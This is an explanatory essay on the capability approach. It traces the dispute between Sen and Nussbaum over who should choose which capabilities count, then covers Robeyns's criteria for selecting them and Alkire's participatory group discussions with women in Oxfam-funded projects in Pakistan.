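# Asking Communities What They Value: Participatory Lists of Capabilities

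## What capabilities are, and why the list is disputed

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people live, and how well a society serves them, by what they are able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in his 1979 Stanford lecture *Equality of What?*, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a partial theory of justice on it. Development economists use it as an alternative to ranking countries by national income, and it underlies the United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Reports.

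Anyone who applies the capability approach has to say which abilities count, and its two founders disagree about who should decide. Nussbaum proposes a list of ten for every society, while Sen thinks the people whose lives are in question should choose. A few researchers have asked such people directly, in Pakistan, South Africa and elsewhere.

### Functionings and capabilities

A functioning is something a person does or is. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) include being well nourished, being literate, caring for a child and voting. The term is morally neutral, so taking drugs and belonging to a criminal network are functionings too. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up. Gandhi on hunger strike and a famine victim are both starving, as Sen (2005) observes in *Human Rights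 and Capabilities*, but Gandhi could have eaten. A survey that recorded only nutrition would not show this difference.

Sen's standard illustration of a capability is a bicycle. In his 1982 Dublin lecture *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), he used it to separate four things that economists tend to conflate. The bicycle is a commodity, and its relevant characteristic is transport. It lets the owner get about in a way he otherwise could not, and this ability is the capability. Getting about may then give him pleasure, which economists call utility. Sen locates the standard of living in the capability.

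A person who owns a bicycle may be unable to ride it for several reasons, which Robeyns (2005), in *The Capability Approach*, groups as personal, social and environmental "conversion factors". The owner may have a disability, or may never have learned to cycle. There may be no paved roads. Law or custom may forbid women to cycle without a male relative. An inventory of the household's possessions would not show any of these obstacles.

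Opportunities also have to be available together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor single parent in a country without decent social provision, who could either take a job that feeds the family or stay at home to look after the children, but not both. An interviewer who asked her about work and childcare separately might record two capabilities when she can choose only one of them.

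### Why income and happiness are not enough

Sen objects to income as a measure because people need different amounts of it to reach the same capability. Some of the differences are bodily. In the 1982 lecture he noted that the people of Kerala had the lowest average calorie intake in India and also the longest lives, which he attributed partly to distribution and medical care and partly to lower physical requirements. Other differences are social. Adam Smith observed that in eighteenth-century England even the poorest respectable person would be ashamed to go out without leather shoes. Appearing in public without shame is the same capability in rich and poor countries, but it costs more in rich ones. Sen therefore considers poverty absolute in terms of capabilities, though often relative in terms of goods.

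The objection also applies to measures broader than income. The political philosopher John Rawls had proposed comparing people by their "primary goods", which include rights, liberties and opportunities as well as income and wealth. Sen granted that the list was broad but still found an element of "fetishism" in it, because it covers good things but not what those things do for the people who have them.

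Sen argued against using happiness as the measure of how well off people are with a thought experiment about a disabled man who gets less satisfaction than others from each additional unit of income. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total satisfaction, will give him less money than the others because they get more satisfaction from it. Rawls's rule for distributing primary goods will give him neither more nor less because of his disability. A rule that equalises satisfaction will help him if he is unhappy. Sen then supposes that the man is cheerful, because he has a sunny temperament, has modest hopes, or expects a reward in the afterlife. The last rule now gives him no help either, though he still cannot get about. Anyone who thinks he still has a claim to help must base it on his inability to do so. The argument depends on the reader sharing the intuition that he has such a claim, and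 someone who thinks his contentment removes it has no reason to accept the argument.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* quotes a 1985 passage in which Sen discusses beggars, landless labourers, overworked servants and subjugated housewives. These people tend to come to terms with their situation, so a measure of satisfaction understates what they lack. A preference that has shrunk or shifted to fit what a person's circumstances allow is usually called an adaptive preference. Sen still counts being happy as one functioning among many.

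This creates a difficulty for anyone who plans to ask people what they value. If a woman can grow used to poor health and report that she is satisfied, she can presumably also leave health out when an interviewer asks her what matters in life. The best reply available to Sen seems to be the distinction between a feeling and a considered judgement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he faults utilitarian measures for neglecting people's reflective valuations as well as their physical condition. People can change a judgement when they hear a reason or new information, and a discussion can supply both. Adaptation is therefore less damaging to a well-run discussion than to a satisfaction score, though the problem largely remains.

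### Nussbaum's central list

Sen's 1979 lecture named a few basic capabilities (moving about, meeting one's nutritional needs, having clothes and shelter, taking part in the life of the community) and left the matter there. He said that any application would depend on the culture, especially in how much weight each capability received. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, goes a good deal further. She begins with the idea of human dignity, asks what a life worthy of that dignity requires, and arrives at ten central human capabilities:

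1. Life: living to the end of a human life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: good health, including reproductive health, with adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: free movement, safety from violence, and choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind, with an adequate education and freedom of expression and worship.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving and forming attachments without overwhelming fear.
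6. Practical reason: forming one's own idea of a good life and planning for it.
7. Affiliation: living with others and caring about them, and having their respect as an equal.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and the natural world.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, and holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

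The list sets out what every government owes its citizens. A constitution should guarantee everybody some threshold level of each item, and a society that leaves people below the threshold is to that extent unjust, however rich it is. A government cannot make up for neglecting one item by doing more on another. It owes citizens opportunities, which they may choose not to use. The Amish, for example, think it wrong to take part in politics. They can support a right to vote that they will never use, but compulsory voting would violate their beliefs.

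Nussbaum makes several allowances for differences between societies. She words the items generally so that each country can work out the details. For example, a law on free speech that suits Germany might be too restrictive for the United States. She calls the list open-ended and has revised it over the years. She also separates justifying the list from enforcing it. Other countries may use it to persuade a government, but she reserves military and economic sanctions for grave cases involving crimes against humanity.

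### The exchange of 2003–2004

Nussbaum published this version of the list in *Feminist Economics*, in an article that also criticized Sen. He wrote of expanding freedom in general, which she argued a society cannot coherently pursue. Some freedoms limit others. If companies are free to pollute, for example, citizens are not free to enjoy clean air. Some freedoms are trivial, such as the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet. Others are bad, and she cites the legal freedom, which many countries still gave husbands, to force sex on their wives. A government that aims only to promote capabilities has no way to distinguish among these freedoms. Nussbaum reports that when she raised the point with Sen at a meeting in Bielefeld in 2001, he answered that freedom is always good in itself, although people can use it badly, as a man can use his strength to beat a woman. She found this unconvincing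 because some freedoms, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race, are unjust by definition.

In one of her examples, motorcyclists might pay a good deal to get rid of helmet laws, while many citizens would pay little to keep the vote, and some would want to be paid to vote. She still holds that the vote is a basic entitlement and that riding without a helmet is not. If she is right, how strongly people want something is a poor guide to whether it belongs on the list, and a questionnaire that measures strength of preference would measure the wrong thing.

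She also considers the suggestion that each nation should draw up its own list through public discussion. She accepts this for settling the details and putting the list into effect, but not for justifying it. Many traditions have treated women as second-class citizens and considered this just, and she sees no reason why a country's refusal to recognise girls' education should make the refusal right. The demands of Gandhi, Martin Luther King and the early feminists had good justifications long before most people accepted them.

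Sen replied in the same journal with *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), and repeated his argument that September in the address that became *Human Rights and Capabilities*. He doesn't object to lists. He has made several himself, and he calls Nussbaum's extremely useful for setting out minimal rights. But he opposes "one pre-determined canonical list of capabilities" that theorists draw up without public discussion and then treat as complete. Leaving a capability off such a list, he points out, gives it a weight of zero in every future exercise, whatever the exercise is for.

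Sen gives three reasons against a single fixed list of capabilities. First, lists serve different purposes. When the economist Mahbub ul Haq asked him in 1989 to help design what became the Human Development Index, a deliberately short list was right because the index had to use statistics that countries already collected. Second, conditions change. In 1947, newly independent India could sensibly concentrate on elementary schooling and basic health without worrying much about communication across the country, but after the internet arrived, access to it became an important capability for all Indians. Third, people learn from discussion. Feminist economists, for example, drew attention to the importance of freedom from imposed family roles, which earlier lists had barely recognised.

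The two positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Sen objects to a list fixed forever, which he likens to a mausoleum, but Nussbaum says plainly that hers is open to revision. Sen does not treat a community's current beliefs as final. He uses "public reasoning" to mean open discussion in which people have adequate information and outsiders may join, and he denies that silence under a repressive government counts as agreement. Nussbaum seems right that nobody can use the approach without some list and that any list has to exclude things, but that does not mean every user needs the same one. People drafting a constitution and people designing a poverty survey could reasonably use different lists, and most of her examples concern constitutions.

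Nussbaum and Sen still disagree about what gives an item its authority. Nussbaum thinks a good philosophical argument can justify an item before the public has accepted it, while Sen thinks the item has to survive public scrutiny. Several later writers, including Jansson (2016) in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argue that Sen's procedure has assumptions about value built into it.

### From principle to fieldwork

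If the people concerned should choose, researchers need a way to find out what they would choose, and Sen says little about how to do this. Alkire (2008), who sides with him against a single list, warns in *Choosing Dimensions* that the approach may disappoint readers who expect it to supply a distinctive method for discovering what a group values. She finds that researchers who measure poverty select their dimensions (broad headings such as health or education) in five ways. They use whatever data exist; make assumptions, perhaps from a theory; borrow a list that others have agreed on; run continuing group deliberation; or study people's values and behaviour empirically. Only the last two require researchers to go to the people concerned. Alkire's main complaint is that most researchers never say which method they used or why, a habit that Robeyns's selection criteria are meant to correct.

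Sen sets a modest standard of agreement. In a passage that Alkire quotes, he does not ask for a referendum, only that the weights stay open to criticism and have reasonable public acceptance. People also do not have to agree on a complete ranking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with four people who think a unit of literacy is worth a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. If *w* is the weight on literacy and health has a weight of 1, a policy that provides one unit of literacy and two of health scores *w* + 2, and a policy that provides two of literacy and one of health scores 2*w* + 1. The first policy scores higher by 1 − *w*, which is positive for all four people, so they all prefer it even though each gives literacy a different weight.

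A researcher could therefore learn something useful even if people's answers never converge. To collect those answers, the researcher must decide whom to ask, who else should be present, whether to show people a list or let them write their own, and what to do with an answer that looks like resignation. Sen doesn't settle these questions in his writings on lists, and Nussbaum has less need to because she justifies her list by argument.

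## Setting rules for choosing capabilities before the fieldwork

Researchers who want to compare how well people live must first choose which dimensions to measure, and that choice determines what they will observe and what they will miss. For example, they will not learn about violence at home from a survey that doesn't ask about it. Ingrid Robeyns makes this point about every use of the capability approach in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (2017), and she had earlier proposed a set of rules for choosing the dimensions.

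### Objections to measuring with Nussbaum's list

Robeyns (2003), in *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality*, argues against endorsing any definitive list of capabilities. Adopting Nussbaum's list of ten would be the quickest way to start collecting data, but Robeyns objects, on grounds of knowledge and legitimacy, to using it to measure the quality of life.

The objection about knowledge is that a philosopher who reasons from an idea of human dignity has limited evidence about lives very different from her own, and no reliable way to find out what she has overlooked. Nussbaum's revisions of the list partly answer this objection. The objection about legitimacy would stand even if all ten items were correct, because the people whose lives the list is meant to measure had no part in choosing it. Nussbaum's view that a good argument is justification enough seems stronger for a constitution,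 which has to protect people from their neighbours' prejudices, than for a survey of how people's lives are going.

Robeyns therefore prefers rules about how to choose. She recognises that a researcher who follows them can still end up with a biased list, because the researcher decides what to read and whom to consult.

### The five criteria

The 2003 article has five criteria, but later users have not always kept to that number. For example, a 2006 study that asked children about their opportunities used four steps.

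Explicit formulation, the least demanding of the criteria, requires the researcher to write the list down, discuss it and defend it. An economist who builds a poverty index from income, schooling and child mortality and presents the results without explaining that choice would not meet this criterion. Alkire points out that readers could not tell whether the economist used these dimensions because the figures were convenient, because other indices use them, or because poor people care about them. Each reason is open to different objections. She agrees with Robeyns that even one short paragraph of explanation would be valuable.

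Methodological justification requires the researcher to describe how the list was made and show that the method suits the purpose. Suppose a researcher asks twenty village headmen what villagers value and publishes their answers as the villagers' priorities. The list is explicit, but the researcher would also have to say why headmen can speak for women and landless tenants. The right method depends on how the list will be used. In her later book, Robeyns points out that a theory of political justice has to consider how far a government may legitimately intervene, whereas an account of how someone's life is going does not. She also thinks moral principles that bind everybody need a more demanding justification than proposals citizens put to one another in public debate.

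Sensitivity to context concerns a list's level of abstraction more than respect for local culture. The list should suit the debate that the researcher is joining. Philosophers can usefully discuss "control over one's environment", Nussbaum's heading for political participation, property and work. An interviewer who put that phrase to a tenant farmer would fail the criterion, and would do better to ask whether he can speak at the village meeting or whether the landlord can evict him. Someone drafting a constitution would make the opposite mistake by copying in the details of one district's irrigation.

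Under the criterion Robeyns calls different levels of generality, a researcher making a list for empirical work or policy should draw it up in at least two stages. She first writes an ideal list, ignoring limits on data, money and political feasibility, and then cuts it down to what she can measure or carry out. If she instead starts from the columns of a household survey and leaves out domestic violence because the survey doesn't cover it, readers will not learn that anything is missing. The constraints may also be temporary, and if the ideal list is on record, the next survey can add the question.

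Robeyns describes these constraints in more detail in her 2017 book: researchers run short of time and money, they do not always understand colleagues from other disciplines, and social or political pressure keeps some questions out of surveys. She accepts that in practice the available database may have to determine the selection. But she asks researchers to name the dimensions they would have included if they could, and perhaps to offer an informed guess about how much difference the missing ones would have made. This takes little work, and it seems to be the most useful part of the scheme for later readers of the results.

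The criterion of exhaustion and non-reduction requires that the list include every important element and that no element reduce to another, though Robeyns tolerates some overlap. For example, a list might have four equally weighted items: being well nourished, having enough to eat, not going hungry, and being able to read. It omits safety, health care and much else, so it is not exhaustive. It also counts food three times. A household that eats well but cannot read scores three out of four, while one that can read but goes hungry scores one. If food were a single item, the two households would score the same.

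### Robeyns's list for gender inequality

Robeyns applied the criteria to gender inequality in Western societies. She drafted a list freely, checked it against academic, political and grassroots writing on gender, compared it with other lists, and discussed it with other people. The final list has fourteen items. The last column of the table gives the nearest of Nussbaum's ten capabilities for each item, although some matches are loose.

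| Item in Robeyns's list | What a person is able to do or be | Nearest item in Nussbaum's list |
|---|---|---|
| Life and physical health | Be physically healthy and live a life of normal length | Life; bodily health |
| Mental well-being | Be mentally healthy | Emotions, in part |
| Bodily integrity and safety | Live safe from violence of any sort | Bodily integrity |
| Social relations | Belong to social networks, and give and receive support | Affiliation |
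| Political empowerment | Take part in political decisions with a fair share of influence | Control over one's environment |
| Education and knowledge | Get an education, and use and produce knowledge | Senses, imagination and thought |
| Domestic work and nonmarket care | Raise children and take care of others | No close match |
| Paid work and other projects | Work in the labour market or undertake projects, including artistic ones | Control over one's environment |
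| Shelter and environment | Have shelter in safe and pleasant surroundings | Bodily health, for shelter |
| Mobility | Get about | Bodily integrity |
| Leisure activities | Engage in leisure | Play |
| Time-autonomy | Decide how to spend one's own time | Practical reason, loosely |
| Respect | Have others' respect and live with dignity | Affiliation |
| Religion | Live, or choose not to live, according to a religion | Senses, imagination and thought |

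Most of the fourteen items in Robeyns's list have a counterpart in Nussbaum's, but only Robeyns gives unpaid care and control over one's time their own headings. They matter for her purpose, which is to study inequality between women and men. Suppose a couple have a child, and the woman gives up half her paid hours to look after the child while the man works longer to make up the income. The household's income does not change, and neither does anyone's health, schooling or right to vote. A researcher would have to ask about care and time as well to find the large change in the couple's lives. Nussbaum's item on living in relation to other species has no counterpart in Robeyns's list, presumably because it has little to do with inequality between women and men.

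Robeyns then surveyed empirical studies of each dimension. Women were worse off than men on some, better off on a few and about level on others. For the rest, the evidence did not support a clear verdict. A verdict on care, for example, can be hard to reach because a mother who does nearly all the childcare has achieved the functioning of raising children but may have had little choice about the hours.

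This difficulty arises because most of the data record functionings, while the theory is about capabilities. Robeyns argues that for groups, though not for individuals, inequality in functionings can stand in for inequality in capabilities. One woman may stay out of politics because she dislikes it. But taste is a less convincing explanation when women in general hold far fewer political offices than men, because two large groups with the same opportunities should make broadly similar choices.

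Pomona College's *Capabilities and Gender*, a set of teaching notes on the article, records a student's objection to this argument. Robeyns seems to assume that everybody would want the roles men now occupy if nothing had distorted their preferences. The class found several innocent explanations of the differences, including possible innate differences between men and women. Or women might have richer social lives and reasonably prefer less demanding careers in order to keep them. In that case, men could be the ones who are wrong about what is good in life. The notes conclude that the objection is weaker against a modest version of the argument, which says only that equal opportunities would produce more equal results than those we see.

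Robeyns later concedes that much depends on why women do most of the unpaid work. If the reason is their talents and preferences, the traditional division of labour may give both partners as much well-being as they can get, but if it is social expectations and men's greater power in the household, the same division looks unjust. A table of functionings cannot show which is the case. Asking the women would provide some evidence, but it would not be conclusive, because their preferences may have adapted to their circumstances.

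The Pomona notes also question how much Robeyns's procedure differs from Nussbaum's. Both scholars propose a list to academic or at least highly educated feminist audiences, get comments, amend the list and repeat the process, and their lists end up similar. A second, shorter note from Pomona College is more favourable. It credits Robeyns with avoiding the complaint that her list comes from an ivory tower by building it with a diverse group of collaborators. These assessments are compatible, because consulting many scholars will catch some mistakes that one would miss, but scholars have much in common, and a blind spot that most of them share would probably survive.

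### Alkire's five ways of selecting dimensions

Robeyns's criteria require researchers to justify their method but don't list the methods available. Alkire found five in use, each with strengths and weaknesses.

Alkire first separates several reasons for caring about a dimension, using a deliberately unlikely example. A poor rural community believes that good cricketers become more productive and sociable workers in the technology jobs that most of its pupils hope to get. Researchers might record cricket skills to test this belief or, if the local school decides to teach cricket, to see whether the teaching works. Being bad at cricket is not part of being poor in either case. Alkire defines poverty as a lack of capabilities, and only dimensions that matter for their own sake belong in a measure of it. People who are asked what they value often name a means, such as a road or a loan, so interviewers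 have to ask what it is for.

Using existing data is the cheapest of the five methods, and it lets researchers cover whole countries and follow changes over decades. Robeyns describes a 1997 study in which Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi used a Chilean household survey to test whether income captures basic shortfalls in health, schooling and child nutrition. She found that income in itself was an insignificant predictor of them, which undermined the usual practice of identifying the poor by income. The method's weakness is that existing data contain what some earlier official or researcher thought worth counting, which may not be something people value.

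Other researchers base their assumptions about what matters on informed guesses or on a theory. Nussbaum's list is the most developed example of the theory-based approach. A theory can support criticisms that a society's own members do not yet make, and readers who know the theory can argue with it. A guess is harder to argue with, especially if the researcher has not noticed making one. Neither method shows whether the people concerned would agree. Alkire doesn't reject theory altogether. In earlier work she combined it with participation, taking broad dimensions from the legal philosopher John Finnis, who bases his account of human flourishing on practical reasoning, and proposing that communities fill in the details by deliberating.

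A third option is to borrow a list that already has public consensus behind it. International human rights treaties are the obvious source, and Robeyns cites work by Polly Vizard that selects capabilities from them. This has a considerable political advantage, since a government that has signed a treaty can't easily dismiss the list as a foreign academic's opinion. But diplomats and officials negotiated the treaties, and their agreement is weak evidence of what a particular village or neighbourhood would put first. Treaty language is also general, so a researcher still has to decide what, say, an adequate standard of living means in the place she is studying.

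Continuing deliberation comes closest to what Sen means by public reasoning. People meet, give reasons, hear objections and return to the list later, so they can reconsider their first answers and correct the researcher's misunderstandings. A single workshop, by contrast, records only what people thought on one afternoon. However, deliberation takes a lot of time, and a landowner or an older man may dominate the discussion while others keep quiet. The results are also hard to compare between places because each group words its own headings.

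Finally, researchers can collect evidence about people's values or behaviour through interviews, surveys or observation. A survey can reach thousands of people, including those who would never speak at a meeting, and ask them all the same question in private. But respondents rarely hear a reason to reconsider their answers, so adaptive preferences are harder to detect. Behaviour is even harder to interpret. Parents who keep a daughter at home may think schooling is worthless for girls, or they may fear the road to the school, and attendance records look the same in both cases.

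A sensible researcher would combine several of these methods, and the criterion about levels of generality suggests one way to do so. She could draw up the ideal list through deliberation or interviews, then use existing data to determine how much of it is feasible for now. If she started with the data, the people she consulted could comment only on a list she had already shortened to fit them.

### What the criteria leave open

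Robeyns's five criteria do not require a researcher to ask people what they value. A scholar could meet all five by drawing up a list from reading alone, publishing it, explaining why reading was the right method, pitching the list at a suitable level, separating the ideal from the feasible, and checking for gaps and overlaps. Robeyns's own list came fairly close to this. She says that in her 2003 method she made her value judgements explicit but stayed close to the existing practices of the social sciences, which she assumed were a sound source of knowledge. The method is reasonable for her purpose of showing what the capability approach adds to an analysis of income, but it would be less suitable for finding out what women in a particular town want their council to do.

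The criteria also do not guarantee that two careful researchers will agree. Suppose both study the towns of Easton and Weston. One selects health, schooling and the opportunity to practise a religion, and the other selects health, schooling and control over one's time. People in both towns have good health and schooling. In Easton they can worship freely but work such long hours that they have no control over their time. In Weston they have plenty of free time, but the authorities have closed the places of worship. Both researchers can publish their lists and defend their methods, yet the first finds that people live better in Easton and the second finds that they live better in Weston.

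If religion and free time both matter, the demand for exhaustion rules this out, because at least one of the two lists lacks something important. The researchers could then combine their lists, although they would still have to decide how much each item counts. But the first researcher may sincerely believe that control over one's time is a luxury, and the second that religion is a private matter which a measure of well-being should leave out. Exhaustion is the only one of the criteria that depends on what is really valuable, so it is the only one that a procedure cannot check. Applying it requires someone to judge what is important, which brings back the disagreement between Nussbaum and Sen about whose judgement that should be.

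A list that meets every criterion can still lose an item when the researcher assigns weights. Robeyns discusses a proposal by the economist Erik Schokkaert to weight each functioning by how much it contributes to people's satisfaction with life. A functioning that contributes nothing gets a weight of zero, which she points out is the same as deleting it. If people in poor health have grown used to it and say they are as satisfied as everyone else, this method could remove health from the measure even though the community had put it on the list. The criteria concern selection, so a researcher who wants to follow their spirit would need to justify the weights as well.

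The criteria are worth keeping despite these limits. In the example of the two towns, readers can at least see that the verdicts differ because of religion and free time, and can argue about that. If both researchers had reported only a total score, readers would have taken the disagreement for a problem with the data.

Alkire adds a condition that goes further than the five criteria. If a list is meant to represent a community's well-being and guide policy, the people involved should be able to examine it critically, keep challenging it, and amend it if it falls short. This would rule out a list that appears in a journal and then determines how officials spend money in a district where nobody has seen it. But the condition is vague about how much people should participate. People can't object to a list they have never heard of, so someone has to either bring it to them or start from what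 they say.

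## Guided group discussion: Alkire's study of three projects in Pakistan

In *Valuing Freedoms*, Alkire (2002) studied three small development projects in Pakistan by starting from what people said and also using a prepared list. Local facilitators asked groups of women what each project had changed in their lives, and used seven broad headings to check that the discussion had not missed anything important. The women ranked the changes, and the facilitators reported the results to the charity funding the projects.

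### Three projects and their funder

All three projects were meant to raise women's incomes. One gave women from four villages near Senghar, in the province of Sindh, loans to buy goats. Another ran literacy centres near Lahore, and the third supported rose growing in the village of Arabsolangi, also in Sindh. Oxfam, a charity, had chosen and funded the projects with the help of Pakistani nongovernmental organisations. The projects had been running for some time, and Oxfam wanted to know what they had achieved before deciding whether to continue them.

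The philosopher David Crocker (2007), in *Deliberative Participation in Local Development*, describes the study in detail and criticises it. He explains that Oxfam already had several ways of judging a project, including cost-benefit analysis and social impact assessment, a study of a planned project's social consequences, especially harms. None of these methods gave the women much of a role. Alkire's exercise supplemented them with the women's own judgements.

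The projects were already under way, so the women could answer from experience, which is easier than predicting what a goat or a reading class might do for them. But the question covered only what the project had changed. A woman whose health had stayed the same had no reason to mention health, even if she valued it highly. In *Why the Capability Approach?*, Alkire (2005) separates three questions: what people value, which functionings a project should try to expand, and which changes an evaluation should count. The groups in Pakistan mostly answered the question about changes, so a list drawn from their answers would be an incomplete record of what they valued.

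### The seven prompts

The seven headings were life, health and security; knowledge; work and play; beauty and environment; inner peace; religion; and empowerment. Alkire adapted them from Finnis, who looks for people's basic reasons for acting. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the method is to keep asking people why they do what they do until they reach a reason that needs no further justification. For example, a woman might say that she keeps goats to earn money for medicine, which she wants so that her children will be healthy. If asked why she wants healthy children, she will probably find the question odd. Health is a basic reason, while goats, money and medicine are means to it. The basic reasons are not ranked, and each community decides how much each one matters.

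This part of the procedure resembles Nussbaum's, in that a philosopher works out the headings in advance and nobody in Arabsolangi has a say in them. Alkire defends this by arguing that public discussions that begin without a structure have often missed whole categories of things people value. A village meeting about a new well, for instance, could easily end before anyone mentions religion or peace of mind.

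The main difference between Alkire's headings and Nussbaum's central list is that people can have nothing to say under a heading without this counting against the project. If a facilitator asks the goat owners whether the project has affected the beauty of their surroundings and they say it hasn't, the facilitator moves on. In Nussbaum's view, by contrast, a government has failed its people if any item on her list is missing from their lives, whether or not they complain. Crocker shares Alkire's reservations about using a list like Nussbaum's in local projects, because even a loosely worded one may take away a community's chance to decide for itself which effects matter and which come first.

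If a facilitator uses the headings only as prompts, problems that nobody mentions go unrecorded. A woman whose husband beats her, for example, may say nothing under the heading of security while her neighbours are listening. Nussbaum's list, by contrast, includes bodily integrity regardless of what anyone says at a meeting.

The seven headings used in the field leave out sociability, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes among the dimensions that Alkire takes from Finnis. Crocker points out that the headings have no obvious place for relations within families or between friends and neighbours. He asks whether the women raised such matters and, if they did, whether the facilitators had to force these topics under a heading that didn't fit. Some of the women's comments suggest that this was a real gap.

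### How the sessions worked

The facilitators were educated local people who did not belong to the communities they visited. Alkire wanted them to behave in a "participatory manner". They wore simple clothes, met at a time and place that suited the group, respected religious customs, and adapted the method as they went. They encouraged quiet women to speak more and dominant women to speak less. Before and after the meeting, they talked informally with people and dealt with any immediate problems in the project.

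At first they used the seven headings as an agenda, asking about changes in health, then in knowledge, and so on. This seemed mechanical, and perhaps it stifled the conversation, so they switched to starting with an open question. The facilitator explained that the group should think about every kind of effect, good or bad, expected or not, and asked what valuable and negative impacts the women had noticed. The group discussed its answers by theme, whether or not the themes matched the headings. The facilitator waited until near the end to mention any headings that nobody had touched on and ask whether there was anything to add.

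The second version is clearly better for finding out what people value. Women who begin with an open question can raise something the researcher did not expect, and the headings can still remind them of what they forgot. Unlike the agenda, this version also lets the facilitator record which changes the women named before hearing the headings and which they named afterwards, so a reader can tell how much the headings contributed. A group's statement that religion matters is weaker evidence if it comes only after a visitor has asked about religion than if one of the women brought it up herself.

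The group next examined the changes it had named, ranked them by importance, and tried to clarify the values behind the ranking. Alkire says little about this stage in her book, but Crocker infers that the women ranked the changes through discussion rather than by adding up separate answers.

The facilitators then reported the values and rankings to Oxfam. They also compared the projects under common headings and added their own assessment, which the women could comment on and influence. Oxfam combined all this with the results of its standard methods to make its decision. Finally, the facilitators returned to tell the women their own conclusions and Oxfam's. The women could use this meeting to set further aims for their project and choose indicators to monitor. Crocker approves of the return visit, which outside researchers often leave out.

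### What the women valued

Some of the clearest answers come from the literacy classes in Lahore, which followed the methods of the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire. One graduate told Alkire that women think of themselves as flower buds that cannot understand with their own eyes. "But we are not buds, we are mountains," she said. Alkire describes the functioning this graduate had gained as trusting one's own judgement. Another graduate, a mother, remembered a lesson built around the word "food". She had known that her family was too poor for much milk or meat, and she learned that they did not need them. She learned that chickpeas, at four rupees a pound, had many vitamins, and that carrots were as good for health as expensive apples. She valued this knowledge and the better health and confidence she expected it to bring. The graduates also valued their friendships with one another, which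 do not obviously fit under any of the seven headings.

One member of the goat project valued the say she thought the women had gained in other matters. She explained that they "sit together" and follow whoever has the best opinion. Counting only goats and income would not have revealed this. In *Valuing Freedoms*, Alkire wants economists to take an interest in effects that include friendship, being able to buy milk and shoes, and the scent of roses, the last presumably from the growers in Arabsolangi.

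A similar exercise in another village shows what a complete ranking looks like. Alkire's chapter in *Culture and Public Action* (2004) describes Pari Hari, a settlement in the Thar Desert without electricity or sanitation. The women there had never been to the nearest market town and did not know the name of the prime minister. A nongovernmental organisation had helped the villagers set up a men's group and a women's group, bore a freshwater well and start a girls' school. The women named six benefits and sorted them into three levels:

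| Importance | Benefits the women named |
|---|---|
| Most important | Better health; learning how women can pray |
| Very important | Helping others in the village; savings; unity among the women |
| Less important | Girls' education |

Both upper levels include material and social benefits. Very poor women ranked instruction in prayer equal to health and above savings. A funder who assumed that poor people put material needs first would have predicted a different order.

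Girls' education ranked low because the women were judging what the school had done so far. Alkire explains that schooling had not yet produced a visible benefit, so they valued it mainly for side effects, such as the lessons in courtesy, cleanliness and prayer that their daughters brought home. The ranking doesn't show that they thought education unimportant, and a funder who read the table as a list of priorities for next year might close the school just before its benefits began to show.

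The men of Pari Hari, by contrast, thought the most valuable effect was that the women bickered less. The women had also noticed this and included it under unity, but they ranked it below health and prayer. If the two groups had produced one ranking together, readers would probably not have learned of this difference.

### Costs and benefits beside the women's answers

Alkire paired a cost-benefit analysis of each of the three Oxfam projects with an analysis of capabilities. A cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on what goes into a project and what comes out, usually counting later amounts for less than earlier ones, to determine whether the benefits exceed the costs. This works well for goats, which people buy and sell, and less well for a reading class whose graduates trust their own judgement but have not found paid work.

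An invented example shows how the two methods could favour different projects. Suppose a funder can renew either a goat scheme or a literacy class for forty women, and each costs 100,000 rupees. The goats will bring in 130,000 rupees, while the class will raise its students' earnings by 60,000 in total. The goat scheme gains 30,000 rupees and the class loses 40,000, so a funder who looks only at these figures will choose the goats. The students then say that they feed their families better, have made friends and are no longer afraid to speak up. To prefer the class, the funder has to believe that these changes are worth at least 70,000 rupees (1,750 per student) more than whatever the goat owners gained besides income.

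The women's answers show the funder which judgement it has to make, but they do not settle it, because a ranking within one group provides no common unit for comparing that group with another. In her later chapter, Alkire argues that when one option is better for income and another is better for something else that people treasure, neither is best overall. Someone then has to make a value judgement, and she thinks it should be open to public debate and not hidden behind a calculation.

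The lesson about food shows how much the methods can differ. If the mother who took the class replaces apples with carrots and stops trying to buy meat, she spends less and her family may eat as well or better. Unless the analyst makes the effort to put a value on better health, the project appears to have made little difference to her.

Researchers can estimate the value of a benefit that has no market price by asking people how much they would pay for it. But a woman with almost no money cannot offer much for anything, so a low figure may reflect her poverty more than the value of the benefit.

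The money figures are also less reliable than they look. Alkire reports that World Bank economists recalculated the rates of return of more than a thousand finished projects and found considerable gaps between planned and actual benefits. In Mali, a large livestock project depended on an ecologist's 1972 estimate of how many animals the land could support, and an equally qualified ecologist later estimated half that number. These errors concern forecasts, and an evaluation of an existing project should be more accurate. Even so, the errors weaken the case for ignoring the women's answers as imprecise.

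Both methods also have to establish that the project caused the changes. A woman may have grown more confident because her sons have grown up, and her goats may be worth more because prices have risen everywhere. Group discussion is a poor way to separate such causes from the project's effects, though members can sometimes rule one out from their own knowledge.

### How far the facilitators shape the answers

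People often tell a visitor what they think the visitor wants to hear. The development scholar Robert Chambers calls this "inadvertent ventriloquism", and Alkire recognises it as a risk. The risk was probably serious in these projects, because the women had a practical reason to be positive: the visitors were gathering information for Oxfam, which had not yet decided whether to keep funding the projects. Crocker also asks whether the facilitators conveyed Oxfam's preferences, intentionally or not.

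The participatory manner should reduce the problem. A woman is more likely to admit that her goats have died to a plainly dressed visitor who has spent the morning chatting than to an official with a clipboard. Alkire defends this manner mainly because it produces richer information. Crocker adds that visitors, as guests and fellow human beings, owe it to the people they visit anyway. But a group that knows who will read the report may still keep its complaints to itself.

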